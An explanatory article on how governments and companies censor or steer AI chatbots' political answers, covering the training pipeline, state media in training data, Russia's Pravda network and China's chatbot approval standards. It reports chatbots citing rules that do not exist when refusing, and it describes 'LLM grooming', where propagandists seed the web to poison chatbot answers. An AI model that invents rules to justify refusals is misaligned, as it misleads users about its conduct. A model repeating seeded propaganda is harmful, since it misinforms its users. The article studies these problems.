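# Political Censorship and Deliberate Steering of AI Chatbots

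## How a chatbot gets its answers, and who can change them

Political censorship and steering of AI chatbots means changing how these programs answer questions about politics. Governments do it through laws and pressure on companies, and companies also do it by their own choice. A chatbot, or *assistant*, is a product that answers users in conversation. It runs on a large language model, a statistical program trained on an enormous collection of text. The *developer* is the company that trains the model. The *operator* runs the assistant for users and sets its instructions. It may be the developer, a business customer or a government.

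Two assistants can give very different answers to the same question. Leung (2025) reported in *Chinese tech startup DeepSeek's chatbot sparks discussion about AI competition* that the Associated Press put the same questions to ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and to the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek. When asked whether Taiwan is part of China, DeepSeek's chatbot answered that Taiwan has been an integral part of China since ancient times, which is close to the wording of a Chinese government document from 2022. ChatGPT answered that it depends on one's perspective, then gave the positions of both sides and the views of other countries.

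A model's country of origin explains only part of this. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, ran an *audit*, a test that scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. Seventeen models answered ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and in English, and their scores ranged from zero to a perfect ten. DeepSeek's models were at or near the bottom, but MiniMax M2, also Chinese, scored the same as the American Grok 3. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and any answer containing the phrase "One China principle" fails, so the scores measure how closely answers match Taipei's position better than they measure accuracy. Newer Chinese models can also be blunt. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked one of them, GLM-5.3 Flash, whether China violates human rights, and its answer began with "Yes".

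### From raw text to the answer on the screen

A developer first collects text, mostly from the web. The developer decides which sites and languages to include and what to filter out, but other people wrote the text, including government press offices. Changing the collection may take only a new filtering rule, but the change has no effect until the developer trains a model on the result. Users have almost no way of noticing it. In *State media control influences large language models*, a study of how state-controlled news reaches chatbots, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that outsiders don't know exactly what data the big commercial models are trained on.

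*Pre-training* comes next. The training program feeds the collection to the model piece by piece, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every word that might follow. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. If most of the text continues "Taiwan is" with "a self-governing island" and a minority continues it with "a province of China", the model learns to give the two continuations probabilities in roughly those proportions.

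Only the developer controls pre-training. For a large commercial model, this stage takes months of work and millions of dollars in computing, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*. That makes it impractical for changing a single answer quickly. A slant acquired during pre-training also tends to stay. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is hard to remove the effect of particular training texts without damaging the model.

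After pre-training, a model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. First, the model learns to imitate sample answers written by people. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. Some developers also write a list of principles and have a model do part of the rating. Either way, the developer decides what counts as a good answer, what the model should refuse and what tone it should take. A user can't tell from the finished answer whether an earlier version of the model would have answered differently.

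Post-training costs far less than pre-training, and developers are not the only ones who do it. Some models have *open weights*, meaning that the developer has published the trained numbers. Outsiders can then run, examine and retrain the model themselves, and many do. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that 39 percent of all retrained models created in the first half of 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were based on the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba. Ozerov found that some retrained Qwen models lean less towards Beijing than the original, but that the original lean can still appear.

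The *system prompt* is a set of written instructions that the operator places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Changing it means editing a text file, which takes minutes, costs almost nothing and affects every user at once. xAI, the company behind the assistant Grok, has acknowledged one such change that pushed Grok towards a political topic. A prompt can also affect answers without containing any political instruction. When Ozerov added a statement that the model was running inside a company in a particular country, some models gave answers more favourable to China if that country was mainland China rather than the United States.

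Many assistants also search the web before answering, and the model then writes its answer from the pages it finds. The operator picks the search engine and can favour or block sites as quickly as it can change any other setting. People who write web pages also have some influence, without needing anyone's permission, because an assistant can use a page within hours of its publication. When the assistant links to its sources, users can check this stage more easily than the others, but the links don't show which sites the operator left out.

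The last part is the *output filter*, separate software that blocks, deletes or replaces a question or an answer. The operator controls it and can add a name to a list of forbidden terms quickly and at little expense. Users can easily notice a crude filter. The German broadcaster DW watched DeepSeek's chatbot write an answer to a political question, delete it seconds later and replace it with "Let's talk about something else".

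These filters are part of the service, not the model. They don't apply when someone downloads an open-weights model and runs it at home, so any remaining refusals must come from the weights. Ko cites earlier research in which a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's R1 model kept its censorship, while a downloaded Qwen model refused very little except questions about Tiananmen, the Beijing square where the army crushed pro-democracy protests in 1989.

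The wording of a refusal also suggests where it comes from. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, attribute error messages and word-for-word identical refusals to a filter outside the model, and refusals that vary in their phrasing to post-training. This is an assumption, though a sensible one, since a model's wording is partly random and a canned message is always the same. Asking the chatbot why it refused does not help. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a report by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, describes models that cited rules which, as far as the Board could tell, did not exist.

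### The chatbot as a summary of what people have written

According to a well-known view, which rests mostly on the first two of these stages, a chatbot's answer is a kind of digest of public discourse, and its faults are those of the people who wrote the text. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, is the best defense of this view.

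They reject the idea that models are minds in the making and would rather class them with markets, bureaucracies and libraries, which let people use what huge numbers of other people know. A market price condenses the costs and wishes of many buyers and sellers into one figure. A model does something similar with text, producing a "lossy JPEG" of its training collection, like a compressed photograph that has lost some of its detail. Someone who uses a chatbot to help write a cover letter is therefore dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants. Shalizi (2025), the statistician of the four, calls models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". In *AI as social technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) restate the view using "coarse-graining", a term from complexity science for a simplified representation that keeps the main patterns of something and discards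 the rest.

Developers train a model to be right on average, so it does best on what is common in its training text and worst on what is rare, and common views come through more strongly than unusual ones. Differences between the texts available in each language would also help explain why answers vary by language. Most of the models that Ozerov tested, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China when asked in Simplified Chinese than when asked in English. The training text is not a fair sample of public opinion, however. In the UC San Diego article, Hannah Waight objects to talk of AI learning from the internet "in some neutral way", because powerful institutions have already shaped what is there to learn from.

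Farrell and colleagues do address the later stages. They mention the tens of thousands of paid raters, and they worry about the concentrated ownership of the models. But they treat the raters as further contributors to the pool, alongside the letter writers, even though raters work to the developer's guidelines. A system prompt or an output filter doesn't need a crowd of contributors, and one employee can write it in an afternoon. In the 2026 essay, Farrell and Shalizi come closer to recognizing this control, noting that hidden prompts are quick to update and that DeepSeek's training steers it away from direct answers about Tiananmen. Their general description of post-training still makes it sound cosmetic, since they write that models are "post-processed to seem more natural in their interactions with humans" and to handle more complex tasks.

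Nobody understands very well how a model condenses its training text, so it is hard to tilt one precisely by changing its weights. This is a fair reason to think the danger is limited, but it hardly applies to a filter that deletes every answer containing a certain name, because building one requires no understanding of the model.

The results of a Washington Post test are also hard to explain as only a summary of the training text. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, found that the model behind ChatGPT answered almost every question with left-leaning arguments only, while Google's Gemini gave both left and right positions in more than 90 percent of its answers. Both companies train on vast amounts of web text, much of it presumably the same, so the gap most likely comes from what each company did afterwards. This is an inference, because the training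 data is secret, and a company can produce a slant in post-training without meaning to.

### Inherited bias, deliberate steering and two forms of censorship

*Inherited bias* is a slant that a model picks up from its training text without anyone choosing it for the model. For example, a model may praise a government because most pages in that country's language praise it. *Deliberate steering* is a change that a person or organization chooses to make to an assistant's answers, as when the operator adds a line to the system prompt that calls for praise.

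Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, make much the same distinction. They observe that most research on bias in models deals with slants that reflect society at large, whereas they study restrictions that a government forces companies to carry out. The distinction matters because inherited bias mixes the views of a great many writers who disagree with one another and had no common plan. Steering replaces this mixture with a bias chosen by a few people, who can aim it at a single topic and change it within a week.

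Deliberate suppression and unintentional gaps can look identical from the outside. Noels and colleagues say in a footnote that it is often impossible to judge intent, so they use the word "censorship" loosely. Intent is even harder to judge in China, because decades of deletion have left gaps in the Chinese-language web, as Pan and Xu note. A model may therefore lack a fact that its developer never tried to suppress.

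Censorship also comes in two forms. *Hard censorship* is a refusal, an error message or a deleted answer. When the Associated Press asked about the Tiananmen crackdown, DeepSeek's chatbot replied, "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reserves the term for refusals that stem from the political sensitivity of the question. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent is following a safety rule instead.

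*Soft censorship* means giving an answer that leaves out, plays down or misstates something. In one of Pan and Xu's examples, the reply to a question about internet censorship in China praised the government for managing the internet in accordance with the law and never mentioned the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign sites. Users will find this much harder to catch than a refusal, because they have to already know what is missing. It may also now be the more important form. Ozerov found that DeepSeek's latest model still refuses often, but that other recent Chinese models rarely do and often endorse official positions instead.

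Researchers disagree about whether false answers are a sign of censorship. One Chinese model, for example, described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Pan and Xu count such answers as censorship. Noels and colleagues treat them as hallucinations, errors that nobody intended, because they think a company is unlikely to steer its model into making things up. A single false answer proves little, because the models from outside China in Pan and Xu's test were also completely wrong in 6 to 10 percent of their answers.

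### Who can reach which stage

A censor, meaning a state body that restricts speech by law or order, seldom changes a model directly. Pan and Xu explain that the Chinese government makes companies responsible for removing forbidden content and can fine or close those that fail, so the companies' own staff do the censoring, at whichever stage they choose. Elsewhere, officials who have no legal power over an answer may still pressure the company with a private call or a public threat. This informal pressure is called *jawboning*.

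A developer's owner has the broadest control because they can order a change at any stage. If the company also runs the assistant, it can put a new system prompt into use the same day.

A business customer starts with a model that someone else has already shaped and adds its own system prompt, search settings and filters. If the model's weights are open, the customer can also retrain it. The resulting product can reflect both the original developer's choices and the customer's. Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI* describes China Media Project research on attempts outside China to retrain DeepSeek. Retrained versions still gave problematic answers about Taiwan, and one from India also refused questions about Narendra Modi, the country's prime minister.

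An outside propagandist has no access to the company and can only publish text and hope that a search or the next training run will pick it up. This seems to be harder to do against current assistants with web search than many people feared. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, with questions built on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. A government that controls its country's press is in a stronger position, because it can fill much of the web in its own language with its own material. This can work even if the government isn't thinking about chatbots, and Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been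 indirect and unintentional.

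## State media in the training data

Waight and colleagues ran six studies, published in *Nature* in 2026, to find out whether a government's control of the press affects chatbots' answers. They searched a training dataset for Chinese state media, checked whether commercial models had memorized it, and trained a small model on some of it to test its effect. They then compared commercial models' answers in different languages, first about China and later about 37 countries.

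### Chinese state text in an open dataset

Companies keep their training data secret, so the researchers used CulturaX, a public collection of web text in many languages, drawn largely from the free web archive Common Crawl. They compared its Chinese pages with two sources of what they call state-coordinated media, which includes text scripted by China's Publicity Department and text curated by the state. They looked for shared runs of five words and counted a page as a match when its phrasing overlapped substantially with the state text.

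About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese pages, which is about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia, a common source of training text. The share varied widely by subject. It rose as high as 23 percent among pages that mention Chinese political leaders or institutions, which are the pages that matter most when someone asks a chatbot about Xi Jinping.

UC San Diego reports that only about 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Brandon Stewart, who co-wrote the study, explains that other sites and apps copy official phrasing until it is no longer identifiable as official. A developer who excluded every official Chinese site would therefore remove only a small part of this material.

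In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, another family of open training datasets, for pages from state media web addresses. These made up 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages, about the same share as 12 percent of 1.64 percent. The datasets and the lists of sites differ, so the close agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests that counting official addresses misses most of the Chinese state text in circulation.

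Shared phrasing doesn't prove that a page is propaganda, since a critic may quote an official slogan to attack it. The paper calls the measure "not perfect", as Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses* notes.

Finding the text in a public dataset doesn't show that ChatGPT learned from it, so the researchers ran a memorization test, described in *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary of the study. They took the 1,000 most repeated strings of 20 words from the matching text, gave a model the first half of each and counted how often it completed the rest almost exactly. A model that had not been trained on the strings would hardly ever do this. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic, did so roughly 3 to 5 percent of the time, and the range across all the commercial models was 3 to 10 percent. The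 models completed general Chinese web text no more often than this, and sometimes less often. The companies' training data therefore very probably contained the state text many times over. The test can't show whether the state text changed any opinions.

### Adding state media to a small model

Retraining a large commercial model would have been too expensive, so the researchers further pre-trained Llama-2-13b, a small open-weights model from Meta. In separate runs, they trained it on scripted state media, unscripted state-controlled media, and ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX.

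*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, a page on the study's website, explains the scoring. For each question, the researchers compared answers from two versions of the same model, one with the extra text and one without, and recorded which answer was more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra text made no difference, each version would give the more favourable answer half of the time.

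Retrained on as few as 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave the more favourable answer in nearly 80 percent of the comparisons in Chinese. Unscripted state media had a weaker effect, and ordinary Chinese web text was weaker still. The slant also spread to other languages, especially those with similar writing systems, because they share many of the fragments into which a model breaks words.

This is the only one of the six studies that directly shows cause and effect. The researchers chose which text to add and compared the result with the same model without it. The run with ordinary web pages rules out the possibility that any extra Chinese text would have had the same effect.

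The 80 percent figure doesn't apply to commercial models. Llama-2-13b was trained on concentrated state text late in its training, whereas in a commercial model's training data such text is scattered through a much larger collection. Post-training may then weaken or strengthen the slant. The experiment shows that a modest amount of state media can shift a model, but it doesn't establish how far state media has shifted the models people use.

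### The same question in Chinese and in English

If state media influences commercial models, the slant should be strongest in the language the state publishes in most. The researchers wrote 18 question templates, such as whether a given person is a good leader, and filled them with different names, from Mao Zedong to Donald Trump. This produced 828 questions, each in Chinese and in English. Nine annotators then compared the two answers to a question without knowing which language each had come from.

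On questions about China, the answer from the Chinese version was judged more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. On questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8 percent, no different from chance. This second result rules out the explanation that models are simply more polite or positive about everything in Chinese.

The team also took 822 Chinese-language political questions that people had asked ChatGPT from a public dataset, translated them into English and had language models compare the Chinese and English answers. Claude 3 Sonnet's Chinese answer was more favourable nearly 75 percent of the time, and GPT-4o's was more favourable around 68 percent of the time. The human comparison deserves more weight, because in this test GPT-4o judged its own answers and another Claude model judged Claude's.

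These comparisons show only a correlation. The same gap could arise if the raters who worked on Chinese answers in post-training preferred a milder tone, or if people who write in Chinese sincerely think better of their government than people who write in English. The second possibility is hard to separate from censorship because censors decide which opinions stay online. Together with the memorization test and the Llama experiment, the comparisons make state media a likely cause of the gap, but nobody knows how much of the gap it explains.

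### Beyond China

The last study covered 37 countries, each chosen because at least 70 percent of a language's speakers live there. The researchers asked questions about 12 institutions in each country, such as its central bank and its national elections, in English and in the local language. They then compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a yearly ranking of countries.

Claude 3 Sonnet's answer in the local language was more favourable than its English answer 75 percent of the time in the countries with the worst press freedom scores, and 54 percent of the time in those with the best. GPT-4o produced the translations and language models judged the answers, which adds some uncertainty, especially for less common languages. The result is correlational, and countries with an unfree press differ from others in many other ways. Some have far less text online, for instance,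 and a model may perform poorly in their languages.

Li and colleagues found 118 million state media articles in the FineWeb datasets. Small languages may be the most exposed to state media. State outlets supplied 17.8 percent of pages in Uyghur, 8.3 percent in Turkmen and 7.8 percent in Belarusian, compared with 1.0 percent in Russian.

In these figures, *state media* includes public broadcasters that a government funds but doesn't control. The share for Norwegian Nynorsk is 7.7 percent, all of it from editorially independent outlets. Of the Uyghur pages, 58.5 percent come from government-controlled outlets. That count covers the outlets of every government, so it doesn't measure Beijing's share.

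A language's average also doesn't predict how a particular model will behave. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compares four open-weights models built on the same base but further trained for different language communities. The test covered ten disputed narratives about Russia's war on Ukraine, including denial of the atrocities at Bucha. When the questions were in Russian, the model for Ukrainian users resisted the Russian narratives least, and the model for Russian users rejected them most firmly. The paper attributes this to the mix of training text, the languages it covered and the form of the questions. Four models is a small sample, but the result suggests that the community a model serves is not a reliable guide to its politics.

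The team tested the commercial models in the *Nature* study in 2023 and 2024, and developers have since replaced them. The team has repeated the work on the latest models, and UC San Diego reports that the results replicate. Every model in the repeat still gives more pro-government answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also complete the state media phrases considerably more often than the older ones did. Ozerov's 2026 tests found a similar gap between languages.

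The researchers worry most that chatbot users can't see where information comes from. Someone who reads an article from Xinhua, China's state news agency, can see who published it. A chatbot blends the same material into an answer in its own even tone. The paper calls this "laundering", according to Hendrix (2026) in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*. Margaret Roberts, a co-author, stresses that the findings are not evidence that companies set out to please governments. But she thinks language models give powerful actors a new reason to think strategically about what they publish.

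### Russia's Pravda network

At least one propaganda campaign already seems to be trying to influence chatbots. The Pravda network is a group of websites that pose as ordinary news sites and spread pro-Kremlin stories. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a European open-weights model. In *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) count 6.3 million articles for 2025, on nearly 300 active sites that together repeated 115 false claims. Their employer, NewsGuard, concluded in March 2025 that the network was trying to influence chatbots more than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

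For a long time, people could only infer an intent to influence chatbots from the enormous output. In June 2026 Bloomberg described 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under American, British and EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, says that the documents explicitly name chatbots as a target. One plan for Germany involved about 200,000 web pages. This is good evidence that some Russian operators want to influence chatbots, but it doesn't prove what the Pravda network is for or that the plans worked. A hosting company blocked at least three of the agency's sites, and people who run such campaigns have a motive to exaggerate their reach to whoever pays for them.

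### How often chatbots repeat Russian claims

In NewsGuard's March 2025 audit, chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an academic audit from the following month, disputes that figure. It criticizes NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, choosing obscure ones, and mixing up answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

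The academic team asked four chatbots the same 13 questions in two cities, running four copies of each chatbot in each city to allow for random variation. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site. Almost all of these citations came in answers to very specific questions about details that no mainstream outlet had covered. The researchers therefore blame "data voids", subjects with so few reliable sources that a search finds mainly bad ones. Their audit was also small, with every question asked in English on a single day.

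The largest test so far supports their view of the numbers. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) used an automated system to generate 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. They put the questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. When the questions were about Kremlin narratives, fewer than 10 percent of the answers agreed with those narratives, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When a model presented the Kremlin's view, it questioned it more than half the time.

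Other recent tests gave higher figures:

- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, a French model, repeated contested or false Kremlin-aligned claims in about 70 percent of their answers.
- The British think tank Demos found that about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims of a Russian propaganda body under EU sanctions, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). Another 31 percent used the body's narratives without naming their origin, and 52 percent refuted them.
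- In a test by Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, almost a fifth of answers about the invasion of Ukraine cited sources attributed to the Russian state.

Much of this disagreement is about what to count. An answer may link to a Russian ministry to report what the ministry claims, without endorsing it. GDI, which studies online disinformation, picked only subjects with little or no mainstream coverage and counted any repetition of a claim, even with a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 percent of the answers that repeated one, or about a fifth of all its answers in the test. Mistral did so in 48 percent, or about a third of all its answers. Those are still bad results, but the test asked questions that few people ask.

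NewsGuard's audits are useful for spotting failures but less useful for measuring how often they occur. In April 2026, its staff found that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in three of 20 answers to typical users' questions, or 15 percent. One more mistake would have raised the rate to 20 percent. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28 percent for 11 chatbots, but that test used false claims from the news in general, not just pro-Kremlin ones.

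The risk looks small for someone who asks an ordinary question about the war in English. Huo reports that chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time in the NPR and NewsGuard test, which also covered China and Iran. There is less evidence for other languages and obscure subjects.

### Are data voids an alternative to manipulation?

Whoever invents a story also creates a data void, because no reliable outlet has covered the made-up event, at least until somebody debunks it. The academic audit is therefore wrong to present data voids as an alternative to deliberate seeding in such cases. GDI asked about Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that Russian state media had reported as captured. GDI says no mainstream outlet had covered the capture because it never happened. Mistral's eight answers ranged from saying there was no evidence to stating the capture as fact. The audit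 accepts that someone can create a void artificially, but its main conclusion still plays down manipulation.

Blocking the known propaganda sites may not solve this. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, and they almost disappeared from its search results. But Claude agreed with the false claims about as often as before (10 and 13 of 34 cases), though the sample is too small to show a difference either way. If the pattern is real, the claims may have already spread to other sites, as Chinese official phrasing has.

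Most of these audits tested chatbots that could search the web, so they provide little evidence about training data. A chatbot can link to a Pravda site because a search found it, whether or not the site's articles were in the model's training text. Web search also carries its own risks. The rate at which chatbots repeated false claims doubled in the year to August 2025, after developers gave them access to the web and had them decline fewer questions, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

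Li and colleagues measured the effect of search results directly by giving four models state media articles to read before asking them which country a disputed territory belonged to. Articles from one country's state media moved the answers towards that country's claims, and English-language articles for foreign readers moved them most. When the models could draw on the state media of all the rival claimants, their answers varied less between languages but often agreed less with Wikipedia. The study used old models, such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may weigh their sources better.

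In the *Nature* study, Waight and colleagues looked for a generally more favourable tone towards a government, which comes from years of text on every subject, whereas the Pravda audits looked for particular false statements. A chatbot could debunk every false report of a battle in Ukraine and still describe a government more favourably in that country's own language, so the reassuring results on Pravda do not refute the *Nature* study.

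### Who is missing from the web

Developers can try to correct the balance by filtering data before training. TildeOpen's developers removed websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtered Russian-language text on certain topics. They argue that Russian law suppresses other opinions on these topics, so the remaining pages don't reflect what Russians freely think. As far as they know, nobody had done this before. This filtering is also deliberate steering, because a small team decided which political text its model would learn from, although the team explained its decision publicly.

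Adding fact-checking articles to the training data may also help. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR's Huo that such articles may greatly improve a model's answers about false stories.

Independent publishers are withdrawing from web crawls. Li and colleagues sorted the state media pages in English web crawls by whether the outlet controls its own editorial line. Outlets under government control supplied 39 percent of these pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. Part of the rise comes from the labels. The researchers applied the 2025 classification to every year, and it newly counts the US government's foreign broadcasters as controlled. With the 2022 labels, the share still rises from 33 to 82 percent.

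The steep final jump came after late 2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute this to publishers opting out of web crawlers. All state media together make up well under 1 percent of the English pages, so propaganda is far from dominating the data. But governments that want readers everywhere have little reason to block crawlers, and many independent publishers now do. States therefore already shape part of the web that models are trained on, and their share grows when other publishers leave, even if no official has ever considered chatbots.

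## China's approval rules for chatbots

State media in the training data can influence a chatbot without a government order, but the Chinese government also regulates developers directly. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must train it within political limits, test it and report the results. US federal contract rules, by comparison, cover only what companies sell to the government.

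### The Interim Measures of 2023

The main regulation is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued it with six other bodies in July 2023, and it took effect that August. Article 4 requires services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve values that includes patriotism and harmony but also democracy and freedom. It also bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, along with terrorist propaganda, ethnic hatred, obscenity and "fake and harmful information".

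Article 9 makes the company legally responsible as the producer of whatever its chatbot writes. Unlike a social media company, it can't argue that a user wrote the offending text. A company that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model (for instance by further training), and report the matter to the authorities.

Under Article 17, a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any public chatbot, needs a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. In practice, the filing works as an approval. Beijing officials announced in February 2026 that they had cut the average time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), which is still longer than a simple notification would take. Companies must also explain their training data, labelling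 rules and algorithms to inspectors on request, so the government can see things that outside researchers can't.

The rules apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so a company may train and use an uncensored model internally. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it.

The final text is milder than the April 2023 draft. The Decoder reported that the draft required a government review of every model and threatened fines of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. The final version dropped the fines, limited the review to public services and asked companies to take effective measures instead of guaranteeing perfect results. Regulators can still suspend a service if the company refuses to correct a problem or the case is serious, and for most companies suspension is a much bigger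 threat than the fine would have been.

### Thirty-one risks

The Interim Measures don't explain how a company can show that its chatbot upholds socialist values. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, filled this gap with *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003. The State Administration for Market Regulation's national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in November 2025 with the same title and nearly all the same numbers.

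The letters GB/T mark the standard as recommended, not mandatory. But its introduction describes it as support for the filing system, so a company that wants its filing to succeed has good reason to follow it. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek, MiniMax and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

Both documents list 31 risks. Eight are violations of socialist core values, and three of these are plainly political: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism or damage to social stability. The others in this group include terrorism and pornography, and a final item covers anything else the law prohibits. Nine risks are types of discrimination. Twelve concern business misconduct and individual rights, such as copyright and privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields like medicine.

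### Choosing the training text

The company must first check every source of training text, such as a website or an open dataset. If more than 5 percent of a sample from a source is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning it contains any of the first 29 risks, the company may not collect text from that source. After collection, the company samples the text again and applies the same limit.

If the company's checkers judge that 3 percent of a foreign newspaper's articles harm China's image, the company can use the newspaper, but it must then filter all its training text, which should remove those articles. If the share is 6 percent, the company can't use any of the site, even its sports pages and recipes.

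The filtered collection has to pass two more tests. Staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, at least 96 percent of which must be clean, so a sample of 4,000 can contain up to 160 bad ones. Software then checks at least a tenth of the collection, at least 98 percent of which must be clean.

A company that uses foreign text must combine it "reasonably" with domestic text. The standard gives no ratio, and its Chinese word for "foreign" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The 2024 document also banned training on any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. The 2025 standard omits this ban, though the 5 percent limit and the filter probably remove much of the same material.

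These rules can also widen the gaps that censorship has left in the Chinese-language web, because a developer may have to remove some of the few pages that still mention a censored event.

### Keyword lists and question banks

The company also compiles a list of forbidden keywords and three banks of test questions. The minimum sizes are the same in both documents:

| List | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Update |
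|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 10,000 | 200 for each risk to socialist core values, 100 for each type of discrimination | Weekly |
| Questions that test content | 2,000 | 50 for each of those 17 risks, 20 for each of the other 14 | Monthly |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the 17 risks | Monthly |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 20 for each of 13 topics | Monthly |

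Neither document contains any keywords or questions, so each company has to work out what the government would object to. Missing a keyword could get the service suspended, which is much worse than annoying a few users with an unnecessary one. Companies therefore have a reason to forbid more than the law does.

For the content test, the company draws at least 1,000 questions at random from the bank of 2,000 or more, and people check the model's answers. At least 90 percent of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks, so a model tested on 1,000 questions can give up to 100 bad answers and still pass. The company repeats the test using software to check the answers, and the model must again reach 90 percent.

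Giving more than 100 bad answers doesn't necessarily end the application. Under the 2024 document, the company can report that it does not meet a requirement, what it has tried and how it plans to comply. Three responsible managers, including the company's legal representative, sign the report, and the regulator decides what to do with it. The 2025 standard classes such a result as non-compliant but does not specify what happens to the filing.

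Ninety percent is also a lenient threshold for politics. A bank with the minimum of 50 questions for each of the three plainly political risks would contain 150 political questions out of 2,000, or about 75 in a sample of 1,000. A model could fail all 75 and still pass if it made no more than about 25 other mistakes. Companies may well write many more political questions than the minimum. Even so, the pass rate is probably not the main reason Chinese chatbots are so careful, because the Interim Measures allow no errors once a service is running.

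The refusal test is stricter. The company draws at least 300 questions from a bank of questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. If the company draws 300, the model may answer at most 15. With a bank of the minimum size, about 36 of the 300 would concern the three political risks, so a model that answered half of those, or 18, would fail.

A separate sample of 300 comes from the questions that the model must not refuse. The model may refuse at most 15 of these 300, or 5 percent. The topics include China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs" (people officially honoured for dying for the nation or the revolution), as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

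### Training the model and running the service

The content test applies to the model's output before any other software has processed it, so a company can't pass by adding an output filter to an uncensored model. The company has to change the model itself, usually in post-training, which helps explain why a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's R1 remained censored.

One way to do this is to train the model on the company's own test questions and then test it again. Another is to train it on sample answers that annotators have labelled for safety. The company must teach its annotators the relevant laws, give them an exam, and have a reviewer approve every safety label. On political questions, the annotators apply a list of risks that the government wrote.

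Once the service is running, the company checks what users type and suspends those who keep entering forbidden material. The TC260 document set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day. Since 2025, companies have chosen their own limit, which they must announce. They also employ monitors, whose duties include keeping up with national policy, so the restrictions on a chatbot can change with the political line, without a new law.

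A model that runs on a phone is harder to supervise, because its answers never pass through the company's servers. The 2025 standard therefore requires the phone to carry its own filter and keep a log. When the phone goes online, it receives updates to the keyword list. The company has to reassess a model after any important update to it.

### How many services have filed

By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 had completed it by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year. Another 497 completed it in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

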